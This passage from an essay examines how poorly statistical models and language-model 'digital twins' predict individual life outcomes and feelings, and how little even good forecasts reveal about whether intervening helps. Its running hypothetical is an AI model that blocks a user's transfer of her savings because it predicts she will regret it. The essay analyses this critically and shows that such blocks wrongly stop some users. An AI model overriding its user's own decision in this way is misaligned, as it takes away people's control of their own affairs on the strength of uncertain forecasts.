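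*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best R-squared was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even for material hardship, the typical error was therefore 88% of the error from guessing the average, and for eviction or layoffs it was about 97% or more.

The winning models were also only somewhat better than a very simple benchmark model. The benchmark used four variables picked by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. Many of the 160 submissions did worse than the benchmark.

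The teams used widely varying methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, and combining the submissions did not substantially improve accuracy. Medical risk models, by contrast, disagreed enough that the choice of tool made a large difference to individual patients. In the Challenge, the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The hardest cases to predict were children with unusually high or low grades and families that experienced an eviction or layoff, who are the families that are most important for a system meant to prevent harm to identify.

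### What the data missed

If 160 teams make much the same mistakes about the same families, the explanation probably lies in the families' lives or in the data. To look for it, Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many children whose GPA was far above or below the winning model's prediction. The lead interviewer did not know how the child's grades compared with the prediction, but a second interviewer did and could ask further questions at the end.

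Bella had a happy early childhood, with married parents who both had steady jobs. The model predicted that her GPA at 15 would be 3.06, but it was 1.50. After the last childhood survey, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. This left Bella more or less without a parent, and she began to struggle at school.

Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could keep an eye on him. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he had moved to the basement and often played video games instead. His predicted GPA was 3.15, but his actual GPA was 1.75. His mother stopped him from working in the basement, and by his own account he got As in all the other years, so the same prediction would have been too low a year later.

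Lundberg and colleagues call such causes unmeasurable features, because they happen after the data are collected. They found two other sources of irreducible error. Unmeasured features are facts that the surveys could have recorded but did not. For example, Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents later gave Lola and her mother a home. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Imperfectly measured features are facts that the surveys recorded too crudely. Hennessey, asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, chose "not very close", the lowest of four answers. That answer did not capture that the two fought physically, or that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71 for Hennessey, but her actual GPA was 1.25.

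Stories like these are perhaps too persuasive. Many children lose a parent and keep up at school, so a father's death looks like the obvious reason for a girl's collapsed grades only once we know that they collapsed. A model that had included the death might still have predicted a B. The interviews show convincingly that important information was missing, but they can't show how much of the total error each kind of gap accounts for. What mattered differed from family to family, and the interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

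Learning error was probably large as well. If each of the 12,942 variables were a yes or no, they would have 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The teams had only 2,121 families to learn from. An expert who cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered them only singly and in pairs would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities.

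The effect of collecting more data therefore depends on what is added. Adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding facts about each family reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because fewer families match on any given combination of facts. The same trade-off made narrow reference classes unreliable.

### Is irreducible error permanent?

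Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to how people use the word "irreducible". An error is irreducible only relative to the information that someone has measured, and nobody knows what researchers will be able to measure later. The example of the two companies that recorded different facts about their users illustrates this. The model using only fact A had forecasts that exactly matched the rates among users with and without A, so it had no learning error and all of its squared error of 0.205 was irreducible. When a company also records B, the irreducible error falls to 0.1825, although nothing about the users has changed.

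Yan and Rahal therefore use "aleatoric" more strictly, for randomness that would remain even if everything relevant were measured perfectly. They count missing facts, poorly measured facts or outcomes, and imperfect models as sources of epistemic error. By their definition, the help Lola got from her neighbour and the violence in Hennessey's home are sources of epistemic error. They worry that talk of unpredictability will discourage useful policies, and they think life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

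Yan and Rahal are right about the word, and Lundberg and colleagues could easily accept this, since they too say that a change in the recorded facts changes the irreducible error. The two groups differ more in what they expect. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that low predictability will be the norm, at least for forecasts from long-running surveys, except over very short time spans or where an outcome's earlier value is a good guide to its later one. Yan and Rahal's argument doesn't refute this, because if nobody can know the limits of prediction in advance, nobody can know that they are far away.

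The Challenge may have happened to choose six outcomes that were unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected models did no better than guessing the average.

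Some outcomes were far more predictable. R-squared reached 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But a regression on one earlier variable also reached 0.53 for income, and the median gain over a one-variable model across all outcomes was 0.01. The median R-squared was 0.11 for outcomes about only a parent and 0.02 for outcomes about only the child, so adults with savings may be somewhat easier to predict than teenagers.

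These results come from applying standard methods to 2,121 families, and Cantrell and colleagues have not yet run the analysis on the other half of the sample. The results make it unlikely that the six outcomes were a fluke, but they don't show whether richer data would help. The best test of that so far comes from the Netherlands.

### Four million people and one question

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The target group was everyone aged 18 to 45, nearly six million people. Some researchers used survey data, and others used the Dutch state's registers, which record the whole population's work, income, education, housing and family ties, in most cases going back to the mid-1990s.

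| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share of those who had a child that the model flagged | 64% | 66% |
| Share of flagged people who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages above it, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison slightly favors the survey, because 22% of its respondents had a child, compared with 15% of people in the registers. After an adjustment for this difference, the survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model.

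Models using 4 million life histories did not predict who would have a child better than models using a survey of about a thousand people. The main reason seems to be that the survey asked respondents whether they intended to have a child, and when. A model that used only the answer scored 0.64, and the best survey models did much worse when Sivak and colleagues removed it. This is consistent with Mill's view that people know their own circumstances best, though having a child is partly the person's own choice, unlike the survival of a business.

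Extra cases helped little after the first 100,000 or so, and more advanced methods did not help either. A transformer (a neural network for sequences) that treated each life as a series of events and a language model adapted to the same records both scored 0.57, slightly worse than the winning model, which used an established method based on decision trees. All five top register models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Extra kinds of information did help, as feeding the register model's forecasts into the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available.

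Sivak and colleagues also estimated how far chance limits such forecasts. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions mattered, and left conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance, using rates from medical research. A model given all three facts scored between 0.88 and 0.96 in the simulated register population, depending on the assumed share of births due to contraceptive failure. Genetic or health data might explain some of what they treated as chance, which would raise that limit, but including chance in people's jobs, health and relationships, which they left out, would lower it.

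The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 gives Yan and Rahal some support, since the biology of conception can't account for it and better information might close part of it. Prediction has improved on other tasks too. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on German life histories. It correctly predicted both the next life event and the person's age at that event 35.3% of the time, more than double the next-best method's 15%, though nearly two-thirds of its forecasts were still wrong.

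### Satisfaction with life

Regret about a large transfer is closer to satisfaction with life than to births or height. Machine-learning studies of satisfaction have reported rather better results than the Challenge did, though their results vary a lot. *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* covers 23,568 people and reports that its models had an R-squared of 0.36 for life satisfaction and 0.24 for happiness on data not used to train them. The typical error for satisfaction was 1.75 points on a 10-point scale, compared with about 2.2 for guessing the average.

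*Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity as predictors of subjective wellbeing* compares six algorithms. The best results were only 0.13 for life satisfaction, from ordinary linear regression, and 0.15 for happiness. *Using Machine Learning to Analyze the Predictors of Life Satisfaction* reports 0.25 and 0.28 for two algorithms and 0.62 for a third, though all three are variants of the same technique. A gap that wide between such similar algorithms is often a sign that one of them has overfit its training data, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

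Studies like these usually measure satisfaction and its predictors in the same survey, so they show how well someone's depression, health and marriage predict her satisfaction today. An assistant that blocks a transfer needs to know how satisfied she will be in five years, after events that no survey can have recorded yet. The R-squared for future satisfaction is therefore probably lower than the 0.36 found for present satisfaction.

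### Differences between people and changes in one person

These figures also describe differences between people. A model with an R-squared of 0.36 predicts fairly well which people are more satisfied than others, but the user with the savings wants to know whether she herself will be more or less satisfied than she is now. A pattern that holds across people need not hold within one person over time, and can even reverse. Suppose three business owners each have a quiet month and a busy one.

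| | Quiet month | Busy month |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 30 hours a week, satisfaction 5 | 40 hours a week, satisfaction 4 |
| Owner 2 | 45 hours a week, satisfaction 7 | 55 hours a week, satisfaction 6 |
| Owner 3 | 60 hours a week, satisfaction 9 | 70 hours a week, satisfaction 8 |

The owners who work longer hours are more satisfied, perhaps because people who love their business spend more time on it. On average, owners who work 15 more hours a week score 2 points higher on satisfaction. But every owner is less satisfied in the busy month. If Owner 2 goes from 45 hours to 55, a model trained only on comparisons between owners will forecast a rise of about 1.3 points, but her satisfaction will fall by 1.

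Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, argue that psychologists routinely overlook the possibility that group results don't apply to individuals. Group results are sure to apply only if a process is ergodic, which means that statistics taken across many people at one time match those taken from one person over a long time. This requires that everyone follow the same process and that the process stay the same over time, and human moods and habits rarely meet either condition.

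A reanalysis of six studies compared statistics calculated across people with the same statistics calculated within each person. In each study, the same people had answered the same questions many times. The averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large for individuals as for groups, so a typical group result understated how much individuals varied.

The assistant's predictor has the same weakness if it was trained on one outcome per user. Its 80% figure comes from comparing her with other people and doesn't account for how she usually recovers from a loss. An assistant with years of data on her could be used to study her own ups and downs. That might work well for her mood or sleep, but few people start enough businesses to show a pattern.

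### When 80% is the best available forecast

Suppose the assistant's makers have removed the learning error, and no fact they can obtain separates the users who will regret the transfer from those who won't. The 80% is then the best forecast anyone can give. Because it is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 users with that score won't regret the transfer, and an assistant that blocks everyone with the score will still wrongly stop them.

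A model can give such a score even when the outcome is not very predictable. The model using only fact A gives a perfectly calibrated 80% to half of all users, but its R-squared is about 0.10, lower than the best models achieved for teenagers' grades. It can give so many high scores because regret is common in that example, affecting 65% of all users.

The score is 80% whatever makes the 20 differ from the 80, but the reason matters a great deal. They may already differ in some unrecorded fact, such as having a partner with a secure income or a buyer who has promised to take the first year's stock. A conversation with the user might then reveal it, much as one question about intentions revealed more than decades of Dutch records. Or the difference may depend on events still to come, like the death of Bella's father, which no question asked today will reveal.

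The makers could raise the threshold, so that the assistant blocks a transfer only when the forecast chance of regret is at least 95%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no more than about one in 20 of the blocked users would not have regretted the transfer. But a calibrated model can give a forecast that high only for people whose recorded facts almost determine the outcome, and where outcomes are hard to predict there may be few such people or none. The model using fact A never goes above 80%, so it would block nobody, and all the users who were going to regret the transfer would make it.

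## How well AI models predict one particular person

More confident forecasts would need more information about each user, which an AI assistant may have from years of the user's messages or from the user's answers to its questions. Researchers have begun to test how much such information helps by giving a language model data about a real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin.

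### The 85% result

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) suggested that AI models might soon predict individuals accurately. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each participant's full transcript and told it to imitate that person while answering 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The model reproduced the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

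The 85% figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The twins picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 0.85. The division is reasonable, since nobody can be expected to predict an answer that the person herself would change within two weeks. But the twins were still wrong on nearly a third of the questions, so 85% is not the chance that a twin is right, though it's easy to read it that way.

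The ratio also has a high baseline. Random answers would have scored about 33%, and twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%. The two-hour interview added 14 points to that.

### What 500 answers added

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They conducted 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and registered their plans before collecting the data. They built the twins from the 1,784 participants' earlier answers to more than 500 questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

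Accuracy here means 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. The last column of the table is calculated from the correlation.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
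|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 | 55% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 53% |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 | 50% |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. A model given full personal data was 0.119 more accurate than random answers, but a model given no information about the person was 0.105 more accurate.

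Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across participants, one outcome at a time, so it measures how well the twins' predictions distinguish between people. Correctly predicting what most people say doesn't raise it. The model without personal data scored slightly above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r gives a 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π chance of ordering two people correctly, which is 56% for a correlation of 0.20. The R-squared for that correlation is 0.04, so even after the best rescaling of the predictions, the typical error would be only about 2% smaller than from guessing the average for everybody.

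Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each participant. That is an easier test, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others.

Personal data can help a model rank people correctly without making its prediction for each person more accurate. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel over their lives, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A digital twin, meaning a model that simulates a particular person, might answer 3 for both if it is based only on demographics. Twins with full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each rating by a point. An assistant that blocks a transfer when a predicted score passes a fixed threshold needs the score to be right as well as the order.

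The twins also differed from one another less than the participants did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model without personal data than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with six other models. Accuracy across 17 tasks was around 70%, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The twins were often more rational than people are. In a standard scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the refusal rate for twins built on five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Such a twin may be a poor guide to how someone will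 feel about a gamble she took for reasons that careful calculation would not support.

### Splitting an answer into parts

A model can score well by giving the average answer, so *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates the average from what is particular to the person. Suppose a survey asks users to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to put their savings into their own business. The average answer is 40, and one user answers 75 in March and 65 in April. Ahn and colleagues would split her March answer in three steps.

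1. They subtract the average answer to the question (the item mean) from her answer. Her deviation is 75 minus 40, or 35 points.
2. They divide the deviation into a stable part, which repeated answers share, and noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. In her case the stable part might be 30 points, with 5 points of noise in March and minus 5 in April.
3. They divide the stable part again. If she tends to answer 5 points higher than other people on questions of every kind, 5 of the 30 points reflect that habit. The other 25 are specific to this question, and they are what an assistant would most want to predict.

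Answers from many people can show how much of the deviation from the average answer is typically stable and how much is noise, but one person's two answers can't establish this division. Ahn and colleagues used data on 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations from the average answer was stable and 38.8% was noise. The stable share consisted of 54.8 percentage points specific to the question and 6.4 points of general habit.

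The language model's predictions accounted for only 5.3% of the variance in deviations. They recovered about a tenth of the stable, question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. The earlier answers fell short of 100% because they also contain noise. People's answers were therefore far from random, and most of what the model missed was stable over time.

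Ahn and colleagues then compared language models with a rule that gives everyone the average of other people's answers. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the data with repeated answers, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.6, while the rule scored 75.6 and the model 72.7. By this measure, the rule is 93% as accurate as people are about themselves, though it uses no information about the person. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 77 papers on such models and found six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, but none of the six compared the models with this rule.

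The comparison is a little unfair to the language model, because the rule needs other people's answers to the same question and the model had none. A model that comes close to the average without a survey could save a market researcher a lot of money. But a company that wants to override one user can't treat that success as knowledge of her.

The models' predictions did capture some differences between individuals. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions among participants in the mega-study data, the share of variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The models did best where the personal records were relevant. They recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, compared with less than a hundredth on 29 other questions.

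The records contained more predictive information than the models used. An ordinary regression, trained on the same records and on other participants' answers to each question, accounted for 15.4% of the variance, compared with 5.3% for the language model. That is still only about a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable. A better method might predict more, but some of the necessary information is probably missing from the records, because 500 answers on other subjects may have little bearing on what someone thinks of starting a business.

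Training the models further on people's answers made their output look more human but did not improve their predictions. In the mega-study data, the spread of one model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less of what was specific to each person than it had before the further training.

### When more data helps

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a German study, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). It built twins of 500 people from a large household survey, using up to 766 answers for each person, and tested them on 183 other questions. With one model, accuracy rose from about 65% without personal data to 76% with all of it, a gain of 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the mega-study's average. A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to ordering two people correctly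 about 70% of the time.

These results are much better and came from fairly small models, so the mega-study didn't find a general limit. The kind of question probably explains the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the personal data. More than two in five were about housing, employment or income, and fewer than one in 25 were about attitudes, values or personality. If someone has stated her monthly rent, the model can almost deduce whether she owns her home. An assistant with access to a user's accounts could fill in such gaps well, but to override the user it would need to forecast something that nobody has recorded yet.

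Newer models have also improved on the 2024 result. Park and colleagues repeated their test with Claude Opus 5.5 and added survey answers to the interviews. Among 200 participants, twins with both kinds of data matched their own person on 73% of questions and a twin without any personal data on 64%. Twins with only demographic facts matched their person on 61% and the twin without personal data on 75%. People repeated their own answers 80% of the time after two weeks. So with rich data and a strong model, a twin can resemble its person more than a generic respondent.

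The improvement disappeared when Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, however much data the twins had. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and guessing that participants would repeat their own earlier choices would have been off by 0.21. These games are small, but they resemble a decision about one's savings more than survey questions do.

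The data an assistant collects in ordinary use may be less informative than an interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. The models did best on people with middling scores and often placed people with very high or very low scores too close to the middle.

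### Forecasts of life satisfaction

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, examined life satisfaction, an outcome closer to regret. He gave six language models profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked the models to estimate each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The profiles covered family, work, religion, recent hardship and a sense of control over one's life. All six models correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, but their answers varied less than the real ones. Among people with similar incomes, the real answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 2.2 points, while the models' answers had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.6 points, or 24% to 60% less.

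Forecasts can vary less than real outcomes and still be sound. If a forecast is calibrated, meaning that people with a forecast of 6 average 6, then its spread divided by the spread of the outcomes equals the correlation between them. A model with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore produce forecasts with half the spread of real life. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions trained on real answers also compress the spread. The least compressed model had about 76% of the human spread, so to be calibrated it would need a correlation of 0.76, or an R-squared of about 0.57. The study of older parents whose children had left home reached only 0.36, so that model's forecasts probably varied too much.

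Compression matters for the people a protective assistant is supposed to find. Suppose satisfaction scores follow a bell curve with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and a calibrated model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the real scores. People whose real satisfaction is 3 will then receive an average forecast of 6. They are in serious trouble, but most of their forecasts are close to the population average. The model can't spread its forecasts further without making larger errors about everybody else.

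*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested how ten models rated feelings about winning and losing money. The ratings were systematic, but they can't reliably substitute for people's expectations where they differ from the human pattern. Training models to be agreeable and positive might cause such differences by inflating their ratings of how good gains would feel.

### The person's own forecast

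The argument for blocking the transfer requires only that the machine predict better than the user does, and people are not especially good at predicting their own future feelings either. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and their best-known finding about it is the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings.

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict their happiness after a decision on tenure (a permanent academic post), and they expected to be much happier for the first five years if they got it. But among former assistant professors who had received their decision within the last five years, those denied tenure were about as happy as those who got it. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people overlook how well they will come to terms with bad news. Another explanation is that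 people focus on the event and forget everything else that will fill their lives. In a 2000 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, football fans made more moderate predictions of how they would feel after a game if they first thought about what else they would be doing that week.

People also overestimate their future regret. Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2004 that people expected to blame themselves a good deal for narrowly missing a train, but passengers who had just narrowly missed one blamed themselves much less.

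Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that such studies had exaggerated the error. Many of the studies had asked people how they would feel about an event but later asked how they were feeling in general. When both questions were about the event, people predicted the initial strength of their feelings considerably better. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that this critique left out much of the research in which people did overestimate the initial strength. Both sides accept that people often overestimate how long their feelings will last, and that error is more relevant to a decision someone may regret in five years.

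The impact bias doesn't obviously favour blocking the transfer. A user who overestimates how happy a successful business would make her may take too large a risk. But if she overestimates how long a failure would hurt, she is already more cautious than she needs to be.

The size of people's errors is also different from their ability to tell how they differ from others. Suppose two users forecast how satisfied they would be a year after their businesses failed, and both businesses do fail. A model predicts the average, 6, for everyone.

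| | Her own forecast | The model's forecast | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| User 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The model is off by 1 point for each user, and each user's own forecast is off by 3, so the model is more accurate. But the model has no information about how the users differ, while their own forecasts correctly show that User 2 will cope better. The best forecast in this example uses both sources, adding 3 points to each user's own forecast to correct for the usual pessimism, and is exactly right about both.

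The example is simpler than any real forecast, but it fits the evidence fairly well. In the speed-dating experiment, one other student's reaction was a useful guide, presumably because most people react in similar ways. Language models capture much of that shared reaction too. But people's own earlier answers recovered nearly six times as much of what was specific to them as the model did. That comparison concerned present attitudes, and none of these digital-twin studies asked participants to forecast their feelings years ahead and then waited to see whether the participants or the model were right. Still, a model's forecasts can have a lower average error than a user's own without the model having learned anything about her that she doesn't know.

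### From survey answers to life events

Most of the twins predicted survey answers that people gave within weeks of supplying the personal data, or in the same survey. This left little or no time for people to lose a job, fall ill or have a child in between. Predicting how someone's life will go is a different task, and forecasts of outcomes years ahead, like those that Cantrell and colleagues tested, have mostly been much less accurate.

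Even for present circumstances, a language model's general knowledge is much more useful for some predictions than others. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this usefulness by the number of real cases that would help about as much with the same prediction. That number was about 600 for whether Americans own their home, but only about 20 for hourly wages, few enough for a bank or employer to collect easily.

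Twins also respond weakly to changes in the world around a person. Zhang and Ma tested this with a survey that followed the same people through the Covid pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time did not consistently improve their predictions, although the models usually recognized the information. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, for instance, accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% whatever the researchers told it.

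LifeSentence, the model trained on German life histories, is the most direct recent test of a language model on life events. Liu and colleagues cut off each person's history at a random point and had the model predict the next event from 20 types, such as a marriage, a diagnosis or a new job. It predicted the right type 61.6% of the time. An established method based on decision trees reached 58.2%, so most of the language model's advantage was in predicting when the event would happen. Some events are also easy to predict, since someone who has begun military service will almost always finish it.

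The share of cases in which LifeSentence got both the event and the age right fell to around 25% between the ages of 20 and 30, when lives change fastest. When Liu and colleagues named a future event and asked when it would happen, the model's answer was wrong by 4.2 years on average. The people in the test were not in the training data, but they had lived in the same country through the same decades, so the model was not tested on a future unlike the past.

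LifeSentence would also be of little use in the savings case. It generates one possible future for each person without a calibrated probability that this future will happen, so an assistant couldn't get an 80% score from it. Liu and colleagues consider calibrated probabilities critical before anyone applies the model to individuals. The model's 20 types of event also don't include a failed business or regret.

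## Why a good forecast does not show that intervening helps

Even a perfectly calibrated 80% forecast describes only what is likely to happen if the user makes the transfer. Records of earlier users who went ahead don't show how she would fare if the assistant stopped her.

### Potential outcomes

Comparing the two options requires an outcome that can occur under either one, which rules out regret over the transfer because a blocked user never makes it. Say that a user does well if she is satisfied, five years later, with how things turned out. Each user has two potential outcomes, one if the assistant leaves her alone and one if it blocks her. The treatment effect of blocking her is the difference between them. She will experience only one of the two, so nobody can observe her treatment effect, even afterwards. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

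A randomized trial gets around the problem for averages. Suppose the company takes 200 users with a score of 80% and picks 100 of them at random to block. Of the 100 it leaves alone, 20 do well. Of the 100 it blocks, 50 do well. Because chance alone decided who was blocked, the two groups should be alike in other respects, and the average treatment effect is a gain of 30 users in every 100. (These numbers are invented, and it is simplest to treat them as exact.)

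The 80% forecast did not imply this result. If only 10 of the blocked users had done well, blocking would have made matters worse, and the forecast would have been just as accurate.

### How many users the block helps and harms

Users fall into four types: those the block helps because they do well only if blocked, those it harms because they do well only if left alone, those who do well either way, and those who do badly either way. The block may harm some users, so an average gain of 30 doesn't mean that it helps 30 and leaves the other 70 as they were.

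The 50 who do well when blocked are the helped plus those who do well either way. The 20 who do well when left alone are the harmed plus those who do well either way. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the helped outnumber the harmed by 30. The number who do well either way can't be determined from the trial and could be anything from 0 to 20.

| Type of user | If 20 do well either way | If nobody does well either way |
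|---|---|---|
| Helped by the block | 30 | 50 |
| Harmed by the block | 0 | 20 |
| Do well either way | 20 | 0 |
| Do badly either way | 50 | 30 |

So the trial is consistent with 30 helped and nobody harmed, with 50 helped and 20 harmed, and with everything in between. A larger trial would not narrow this range.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a simpler case to explain why the range matters. In a trial of a drug that relieves pain, 10% of patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may have no effect on deaths, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A health ministry might not care which is true, but a patient who wants the drug only for pain relief would.

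### Narrowing the range

We can learn more by recording facts about the users in the trial. Suppose half of them have run a business before, and the results for the two halves differ.

| | Do well if left alone | Do well if blocked | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have run a business (50 users) | 15 | 10 | 0 to 10 | 5 to 15 |
| Have not (50 users) | 5 | 40 | 35 to 40 | 0 to 5 |
| All 100 users | 20 | 50 | 35 to 50 | 5 to 20 |

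The block now certainly harms at least 5 users in 100. The company would also do better to block only the newcomers to business, because 55 users would do well instead of the 50 who do well when it blocks everyone. But even with more facts, the company can rarely work out exactly how many users the block harms. It could do so only if every group had an option that led to everyone doing well or nobody doing well, which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call "a most unusual state of affairs".

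Another way is to try both options on the same person, as in a crossover trial, where each participant gets both treatments at different times, in random order. Dawid and Senn describe one in which participants took two versions of a drug twice each, so that the researchers could check whether the difference between the versions varied from person to person. The researchers found no evidence that it did, and the average over everyone was a better guide to each participant than her own few measurements. An assistant could run a trial like this on small, frequent decisions, such as whether a two-day delay on impulse purchases leaves a user happier with them. It couldn't run one on whether she should put her life savings into a business, because she can't spend the money twice and starting one business would change how she approached the next.

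Mueller and Pearl propose adding data on people who chose for themselves. Suppose the company offers the block to another 100 similar users. Fifty accept it, and 40 of them do well. The other 50 refuse and make the transfer, and 15 of them do well. Based on the trial, 20 of the 100 would do well if the company left everyone alone. The refusers account for 15 of these, so only 5 of the accepters would have done well without the block. Also based on the trial, 50 of the 100 would do well if the company blocked everyone. The accepters account for 40 of these, so only 10 of the refusers would have done well with the block.

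These four numbers are the same as in the table and give the same range of 5 to 20 harmed. As Dawid and Senn point out, a person's own choice works like any other recorded fact. It was informative in this example because users knew something about their prospects that the assistant had not recorded. Letting them choose led to 55 good outcomes, 5 more than blocking them all.

In Mueller and Pearl's main example, trial results combined with data on people's own choices show how many people a drug saves and how many it kills. In the trial, 49% of men survive a disease with the drug and 21% without it. Among men who choose freely, 70% take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't. Men who take the drug and survive therefore make up 49 of every 100, which is as many as would survive if all 100 took it. So the men who avoided it would all have died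 on it. By the same reasoning, the men who took it would all have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21. Women have nearly the same trial results, but their choices imply that the drug saves 28 in 100 and kills none.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, remark that these men were exceptionally good at avoiding whichever option would certainly have killed them. Real choices are less informative, and the method also relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the people in the trial and the people who chose freely come from the same population. Dawid and Senn doubt that they usually do, and cite an arthritis trial with two nearly identical halves, where patients on the same drug had different outcomes in each half. The second is that the block has the same effect on someone who accepted it as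 on someone who had no say. That is hard to believe of an override, since people often resent being stopped.

The company could instead assume that blocking never harms anyone. The number helped would then be exactly 30, but this assumes away the user's main complaint. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) uses the weaker assumption that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, though a treated person may still have bad luck. It applies this assumption to a trial with the same 49% and 21%. Based on the trial alone, up to 21% of patients could be harmed. Data on free choices lower this limit to 16%, and the assumption lowers it to 11.5%. The weaker assumption is also false in the savings example, because the users who refuse the block do worse with it.

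### What to measure when choosing an action

A forecast could still be useful for deciding whom to help and how. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) study this with a mathematical model in which someone measures a fact about a person and then picks an action. They score each possible measurement on how well it predicts the outcome and, separately, on how much it improves the outcome after subtracting the cost of acting.

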